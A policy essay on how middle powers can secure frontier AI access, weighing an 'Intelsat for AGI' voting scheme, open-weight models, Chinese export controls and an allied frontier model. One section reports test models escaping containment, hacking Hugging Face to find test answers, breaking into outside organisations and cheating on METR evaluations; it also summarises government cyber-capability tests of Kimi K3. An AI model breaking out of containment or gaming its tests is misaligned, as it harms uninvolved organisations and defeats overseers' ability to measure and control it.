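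Intelsat's other members did have ways to learn. Comsat had to give any representative on the committee the information he needed for his work. Members could nominate technicians to help assess designs, subject to approval by both the committee and Comsat. Each member could also use inventions from the jointly funded contracts in the shared system without paying royalties. European states meanwhile developed their own technology. France and Germany had a communications satellite in orbit in 1974, and Europe had its own launcher in 1979, the year Comsat's management ended.

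Intelsat's history is encouraging for allies, because the American share of the votes fell from a large majority to a minority within a decade. But the United States still had the most votes when Intelsat chose the type of satellite, the decision the US government cared about most. It wanted geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and need simpler ground stations, so that the system would reach developing countries. The American telephone company AT&T had been working on a different type that suited traffic between rich countries.

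The AGI plan would repeat this order. Its interim terms could last until five years after AGI, so the American share would be largest while the project trained its most important systems. Members might get more votes after the most important decisions had been made. Forethought adds that the United States may be less willing to give up influence later if it expects its lead to grow.

### "Access is not safety"

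Members have reason to want a voice in training both to get a model that suits them and because a badly trained model can harm people who never use it.

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey made this argument from Sweden's position in *Access is Not Safety*, in August 2026. Hatz is a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, and Andersson Lipcsey works for the organisation Accelerate Europe. They treat the June cutoff as evidence of dependency and events in July as evidence of a separate problem. Models that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills broke out of their test environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to look for the answers to their test. Anthropic then re-examined its own tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into outside organisations.

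Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey point to an earlier warning from METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their developers. In June, METR could not reliably measure one of these OpenAI models because the model cheated so often. Claude Mythos 5, the model Europe most wanted, also behaved alarmingly during cyber tests. According to the two researchers, Britain's AI Security Institute said this was the first time it had seen risks around autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

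Giving a state unlimited access to all these models, or its own copies, would not have made any of this less likely. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey conclude that safety depends on decisions during training and testing, such as rewarding a model for being honest and admitting uncertainty, and avoiding rewards that reinforce bad behaviour. States that depend on foreign models have no part in these decisions. The researchers therefore recommend that mid-sized economies build frontier models together.

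The argument is strong within its limits. Hugging Face did not have to be a customer to be harmed by the test, and neither would a hospital or a power company in a country with no AI contracts. A contract for access does not protect against that kind of harm.

The July incidents also show which decisions a voice would have to cover. OpenAI was running its test with safeguards down, in an environment that failed to contain the models, and Anthropic had misconfigured its environments. These were mistakes in internal testing, so a vote on whether to deploy a model would not have prevented them. A member of the "Intelsat for AGI" project could have influenced them only if the responsible scaling policy included containment rules and inspectors checked that the engineers followed them.

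A voice in one project also does little about developers outside it. If members slow their own training and others carry on, the danger may come from those others instead. Forethought tries to solve this by giving the project a monopoly on frontier training, which makes each decision more important but leaves the partners with a small share of the votes. The partnership that Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey propose would give its members a much larger share, but OpenAI and Anthropic would keep training whatever they liked. The two researchers also acknowledge that a partnership would allow its members to choose a strategy other than racing, but would not automatically favour safety.

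### Objections to sharing the decisions

Many people worry that a committee would be too slow. Forethought lists bureaucracy among the main drawbacks of an international project because it could let competitors overtake the project or lead to incompetent handling of a dangerous system. Intelsat's experience offers some support for this worry. Comsat told GAO in 1996 that many members thought Intelsat's rigid decision-making, which often required consensus among countries with different interests, kept it from responding quickly to changing markets. According to GAO's *Telecommunications* (2004), Intelsat's decision-makers came to the same view before they chose in 1999 to privatize it.

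But Intelsat was quick when it was small. It launched a satellite within a year of the agreement and covered the world within five, and most of its early decisions were unanimous. The complaints came when it had well over a hundred member countries and was losing telephone traffic to fibre-optic cables, a loss no voting rule could have prevented.

Delays would matter more in AI because new models come out quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 83 days after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 came 70 days later. If members could hold up a decision for sixty days, as in Intelsat, each vote could take up most of the time between two models. The project could avoid this by having members vote once a year on standing rules, such as the model spec and the test results that trigger a pause, and letting the engineers work freely within them. A small number of founders could be allowed to order a short emergency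 pause without a debate. Delay also matters less if the project has a safe lead, since it is supposed to use that lead to slow down when necessary.

A second worry is that governments would vote on things they don't understand. Few delegates could tell from a description of a reward function whether it would teach a model to deceive its users. They would depend on the company's account, as Intelsat's members depended on Comsat's, and the company would have the most influence because it knew the most, however the votes were divided.

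Intelsat's rules on information and technicians offer a possible remedy, but they favoured members who could afford experts, because each country normally paid for its own representative and staff. A small member of an AGI project might struggle to hire even a few people able to assess a frontier training run, because AI companies would compete for them. The members could instead fund a joint technical staff from the project's budget and give it the kind of inside access that the most trusted outside evaluators get. That staff would work for all the members and could explain to them in plain terms what they were voting on.

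The hardest objection to answer is that a vote may be worthless without control of the computers. If the members voted against a deployment and the host state went ahead anyway, the others would have lost control of the model despite winning the vote. Someone with access to the data centre could also train a second version to a different spec without the other members finding out. Forethought's study of Intelsat leaves open whether members could enforce commitments against a member that had gained a decisive advantage.

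Intelsat's members had bargaining power because the system needed ground stations in their countries and the United States needed an international agreement to reserve radio frequencies for satellites. The founders of an AGI project have chipmaking equipment, data centres on their own soil and, under the plan, split weights and kill switches. Some of that power would fade, as Forethought notes that American dependence on foreign chipmaking could end once the United States has enough chips to develop AGI. A founder's vote would therefore matter most in the early years, which is also when the draft treaty might give the United States two-thirds of the votes.

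A vote has some value even if nobody can enforce it. A host state that ignored the result would be openly breaking a treaty, and its own engineers and courts might object. Those consequences would probably deter it in an ordinary disagreement about data or release dates, but they would offer only weak protection if it believed the model could give it a permanent military advantage.

### Why the levels are not a ladder

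Hosted access, fine-tuning and a held copy nearly form a ladder, but a higher level doesn't always include everything below it. A state with a sealed copy of a model can't fine-tune it, while an ordinary Google customer can tune one of Google's models. A state that received a copy of Fable 5 in June would still have had Fable 5 in November, when a customer paying for queries could have been using Fable 5.2.

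A voice in training fits even less well into a ranking of access levels. In a hypothetical project, Japan votes on the model spec and belongs to a group of four founders that can block a release, but its ministries use the model through an API hosted in Virginia. Singapore has no vote, but it runs a copy of the model in its own guarded data centre. If the United States bans foreign use, Singapore's tax office can keep using the model, while Japan's loses access. If the project decides to train its next model to put American interests first, Japan can try to stop it, but Singapore will get either the biased model or no new model.

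Neither country is simply better off, so a negotiator who asks only for "more access" could easily come home with the wrong kind.

### The six answers for a voting member

The table assumes that the member uses the model through an API and has no weights of its own. The right-hand column applies the "Intelsat for AGI" rules, including the requirement for the founders' consent, which the draft treaty omits.

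| Question | With a right to be consulted | With a founder's vote |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop the service? | The project and the host state | The same; members vote on when to deploy a model, and ending a service is not on the list of major decisions |
| Who decides the permitted uses? | The project | The American majority, except where the model spec forbids a use |
| Who sees the data? | Whoever runs the data centre | The same, unless the members pass a rule and inspectors enforce it |
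| Who can adapt the model? | The project | The American majority decides who may fine-tune |
| Who sets its trained behaviour? | The project, after listening | The members set the limits together, and the engineers decide the rest |
| Who gets the next model? | Whoever the project chooses | Members decide together when to deploy it, but the list of major decisions does not cover who receives it |

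The vote clearly changes only the answer about trained behaviour, because no other level of access gives a state formal influence over that behaviour before the model exists. For access to the next model, a founder's vote is mainly useful for bargaining. The treaty doesn't entitle Japan to the project's newest system, but Japan and three other founders could refuse to approve its deployment until their own ministries got it on the same day as American agencies. They would have to be willing to let their ministries go without the new model for as long as they refused.

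## Can a state gain more autonomy outside such a project?

A founding state that refused to approve the project's next model would need another system for its ministries in the meantime. The better that substitute, the longer the state could hold out, and the more the other members would have to offer for its approval. A good substitute would also give a state more bargaining power while the treaty is being negotiated.

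Economists often describe such talks with the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. Suppose a project that includes Canada is worth V in total. If the talks fail, Canada has c and the other members have p. When both sides bargain equally well, each gets its fallback plus half of what cooperation adds, so Canada's share is

x = c + (V − c − p)/2.

Let V be 100 and p be 60. If Canada would have only 10 on its own, it gets 10 + 15 = 25. If it would have 30 on its own, it gets 30 + 5 = 35. Canada gains 10 from the better fallback, even without using it, and could take the gain as money, votes or a higher level of access. Real negotiations are messier, but a good alternative generally helps.

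A state can cheaply download a model that someone else has published, or spend more to build one with allies.

### Open-weight models as insurance

A government that has downloaded an open-weight model can run it for as long as it has working machines. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that the developer cannot change or retire a copy in use, and that no data has to go back to the developer. An order like the one in June could not shut it down. The state gets most of the independence it would have from running its own copy of the project's model, without negotiating for the weights.

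Open weights can also help when a hosted model refuses a request. During a cyberattack, Hugging Face asked closed frontier models for help, but their safeguards blocked the request, so the company used the Chinese model GLM for its defence, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese summary of an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. Attackers can also download open-weight models.

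Downloaded weights secure a state's access only to the version it already has. Meta published the weights of its Llama models but not those of their successor, Muse Spark. Moonshot AI attached stricter terms to Kimi K3 than to Kimi K2. Alibaba restricts commercial use of the largest version of Qwen 3.8-Max, which might stop a contractor from running it for a ministry. According to @IT, developers are also taking longer to publish the weights after announcing a model, increasingly for commercial reasons.

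### China's proposed limits on exporting weights

Much of this insurance depends on Beijing, because nearly all the largest and best open-weight models of 2026 are Chinese. In July, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that officials had discussed export limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, the developer of GLM.

A formal proposal followed on 16 October. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry proposed 40 additions to its list of controlled technologies and told exporters to register covered transfers immediately, before the rules were final. Twenty-three of the additions concern AI. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, the draft would restrict exports of the weights and source code of models trained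 on "important data" if they have at least two trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. Kimi K3 exceeds the size threshold.

The draft is less strict about published models. It exempts open-source technology already in the public domain and promises streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences, for other open-source exports. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke reads the draft as a sign that Beijing could stop the releases but has chosen not to.

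The Chinese draft would control model weights, which makes it almost the reverse of the American order in June that restricted queries from abroad. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that access through APIs, websites and apps would stay outside the restrictions. A foreign government could therefore keep its account with a Chinese provider, which would see its data, but lose the chance to run the next model at home.

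The US government could interfere with Chinese open-weight models too. In July the White House hinted at banning American companies from using them. By the end of that week, 235 companies had signed a letter in protest. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that governments should store the weights themselves and own enough computing power to run them, because a download site or cloud service can close as suddenly as an API.

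### What British and American testers found in Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and later published its weights under a custom licence, TechInformed reported. In between, the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly assessed its hacking skills. They published the results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

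ExploitBench tests models on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. It measures how far a model gets in turning each flaw into an attack, from reproducing a crash to running the attacker's own code. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, while the strongest models reached it on an average of 20 flaws.

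The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete attacks in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not stated |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| Strongest closed models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

With only ten attempts, one success is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network also had no active defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The result is still a warning to organisations with weak defences, since anyone with enough hardware can run this model.

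The comparison probably overstates the gap for a foreign government. The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get the models with those safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. A cyber agency attacking its own network to find weaknesses might therefore get more from Kimi K3 than from a stronger model that keeps refusing.

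### How far open models are behind

The lag is shorter for general work. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it from the first day a publicly available closed model matched the open model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December, the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind, so a state that refuses to run Chinese models falls about three months further back. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out, but the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

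For hacking and defence against it, the lag is longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3, the leading open model on Epoch AI's cyber index, six to seven months behind the frontier. AISI had earlier found a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. At the rate models improved in the British tests of simulated attacks, a defender whose model is six and a half months behind would complete a little over half as many steps as an attacker with the best model.

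The gap may widen again. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) reported in late November that it could reach nine months. Chinese laboratories are finding it harder to rent advanced chips in other Asian countries, and American developers have strengthened their defences against distillation.

A state can adapt an open model to its own needs as well as store it. AI Singapore, a national research programme, has built versions of SEA-LION, its language model for Southeast Asia, on open weights from Meta, Google and Alibaba. The programme keeps its own training data and tests, so it can switch to another developer's model if one of these companies stops publishing its weights.

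### What most states can afford

Woodward and Rogoyski think most states could run a model at home, decide how to deploy it, and keep authority over the data, and they give rough costs for doing so.

| What the state buys | Woodward and Rogoyski's rough cost |
|---|---|
| Domestic computing power to run open or licensed models | Tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| A model fine-tuned for the national language or a priority field | Under $10 million |
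| Independent testing and trained specialists | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
| Legal control over data, and power to audit AI systems | Modest, mostly legal and institutional work |

The first figure is realistic for security services and critical infrastructure, but not for every use. Servers for a large civil service would cost an amount within that range if the model gave short answers, but far more if it reasoned at length. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerator chips for Kimi K3, which raises the minimum for a small country that wants to run only one copy.

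A state outside the project could not train models at the leaders' pace. The cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020 and is projected to reach one to three billion dollars by late 2027. The state would also need the leading laboratories' experience, which money alone would not buy. But the computing power needed for a given level of ability halves about every eight months as methods improve, so a determined state could train a model as good as last year's fairly cheaply, or download one.

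Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Britain can run and test models on Isambard-AI, and a group of British companies is using it to build an open-weight national model. But Britain lost access to Fable 5 in June, like everyone else.

Under Woodward and Rogoyski's strategy, organisations would buy from at least two suppliers, preferably in different producer countries, keep an open-weight model as a third option, and regularly practise switching to it. A Chinese hosted service is hardly an option for most NATO security agencies, so they would have to rely more on the open-weight model. Governments would negotiate for published criteria, consultation before any restriction, and exceptions for allies, using whatever the producers need from them as leverage. Small states would share computing facilities,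 and all of them would train specialists and fix basic weaknesses in their networks. Woodward and Rogoyski think that last step gives a country short of money the most security per pound.

They do not claim that this replaces access to the best models, and they call a trailing model "a floor, not parity".

### Leicht's case for an allied frontier model

Anton Leicht thinks a floor would fail in the situation that most justifies having one. He had been sceptical of European or allied frontier models, preferring that allies import American ones, use them well, and become valuable enough to the American supply chain to secure access. The June order made him less confident in that plan. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), written the same weekend, describes what it would take to stop depending on the United States altogether.

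His argument has two premises: that the best AI systems will give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the American government cannot be relied on to share them. If both are true, a country needs its own frontier model; otherwise, importing is cheaper. On his reasoning, it makes no sense to build a model that stays a few months behind, because it would be too weak if both premises are true and unnecessary if either is false.

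The choice is less stark than that. The June cutoff lasted eighteen days, and a model three months behind could have done most office work during that time. As long as others publish such models, a state doesn't have to build its own and pays for little more than the servers. Leicht concedes that models close behind the frontier weaken American leverage and suit work that doesn't need frontier capabilities. His stronger objection is that if developers keep their best systems private in the future, followers won't be able to train on those systems' answers or even see what they are trying to match.

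Leicht would begin with the EU, Canada and Australia, because he doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would risk their relations with Washington. These governments would fund a project organised like a private company, with researchers hired from the American laboratories. Other countries could pay for guaranteed access "one rung below" the members, without full voting rights. He thinks the project might deploy a frontier model within about two years of starting.

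### Is $500 billion a reasonable estimate?

Leicht calls his $500 billion over four years an informed guess. The items he lists add up to about that.

| Item | Leicht's estimate, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Three million advanced Nvidia chips, installed in data centres | 275–300 |
| Energy subsidies, dividends and other payments to limit political opposition | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying up parts of existing AI companies | 25 |
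| Renting computing power until the data centres are ready | 25 |
| Power generation, grid improvements and electricity | 13 |
| American coding agents for the first 18 months | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

The data centres would need five to six gigawatts of power. Woodward and Rogoyski put the capital cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at nearly $40 billion, based partly on a consultancy's figures. At that rate, the data centres would cost $200–240 billion. Leicht's estimate is about 30% higher because he expects an inexperienced project buying in a crowded market to pay extra. The rental budget is also plausible, since it would cover 20 months at the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic pays for one of xAI's clusters.

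The $500 billion is far more than the cost of training a single model because most of Leicht's computing budget goes to research experiments, training after the first run, and running the project's own coding agents. Abecassis and colleagues projected that a leading run in 2028 would cost $6.6 billion, little more than 1% of that sum.

The main uncertainty is how much of that research a newcomer needs. Chinese developers came within about three months of the frontier despite restrictions on their chips, which suggests that coming close costs far less than $500 billion. But they may have done so partly by distilling American models, and Leicht wants to reach the frontier itself.

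He may be underestimating the later costs. If the price of a leading training run keeps growing by a factor of 2.4 each year, it will be 33 times higher after four years, and the project would need large revenues or further subsidies to keep up. In a podcast interview with Tom Reed on 19 June, Leicht said he expected that every six months of delay would also add about $100 billion to the project's price, which would put it near $600 billion by December.

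Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, to avoid depending on GPS, which the United States could deny to other countries. But according to Woodward and Rogoyski, Galileo and its Russian and Chinese counterparts together cost tens of billions of dollars, and frontier AI models, unlike navigation satellites, can fall behind within months.

The project would also depend on the United States at first, for Nvidia's chips and for the coding agents its engineers would use. Leicht would have the members deter Washington from blocking either by threatening to withhold lithography machines and other supplies that American chip companies need. He admits that this would use up some of their best leverage for negotiating access to American models. He expects governments to balk at the cost and the risk. In the interview he still preferred integration with the American supply chain,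 and he called an allied model the only true hedge if that fails.

### Keeping a choice of suppliers

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes a less drastic option, in which countries pool work that needs scale, such as large training runs, and keep national control over applications. They would use American and Chinese models where these are cheap and safe, but design their systems so they could switch suppliers. They would concentrate on hospitals, power grids, railways and similar systems, where buyers care about who controls the technology as well as what it costs.

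The Brookings analysis estimates that even an effort focused on industrial AI would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the likely European and national funds offer tens of billions. Public purchasing could supply some of the demand. Leicht's project would cost roughly 5% of the €2 trillion or so that EU authorities spend each year on goods, services and works. If governments committed part of that spending in advance, suppliers could borrow against the orders, as Airbus did in its early years.

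The plan would reduce dependence but not end it. Japan's Noetra project, which Brookings considers a good starting point, plans to train its models on about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Washington may also object. In a draft letter that Reuters reported on in August, the State Department tells countries in the American AI partnership to avoid "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not determine whether the department would send it.

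*Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a RUSI guest commentary by McDonald, Attridge and MacEachern, argues that for most purposes, from farming to health care, a model close to the frontier is good enough if people build it properly into their work. It proposes a British–Canadian partnership with joint purchasing, common standards and shared testing, which other allies could join later.

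The short lag for general work supports them. RedMonk judged that open-weight models had become good enough for practical use by July 2026 at the latest. But a cutoff would do more harm to a state that has deployed AI widely, so wide deployment strengthens its position only if it could move the work to another model.

### What the alternatives are worth in negotiations

Under MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" plan, members and countries in good standing could not train a model with more than 10^27 operations without the project's permission. An allied frontier model would probably exceed that limit. Canada could threaten to help build one before joining, but it could not easily both help build one and join. As a member, it could still keep the option of running a downloaded model, which involves no such training.

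The fallback would weaken if the project succeeded. If the project had a monopoly on frontier training, nobody else would be training new frontier models to publish, and Canada's stored copy would become outdated with nothing to replace it. Canada would therefore have the most bargaining power before it signed, and that would be the time to ask for its own copy of the project's models, or at least for a guarantee that it can keep buying the chips it needs to run models made by others.
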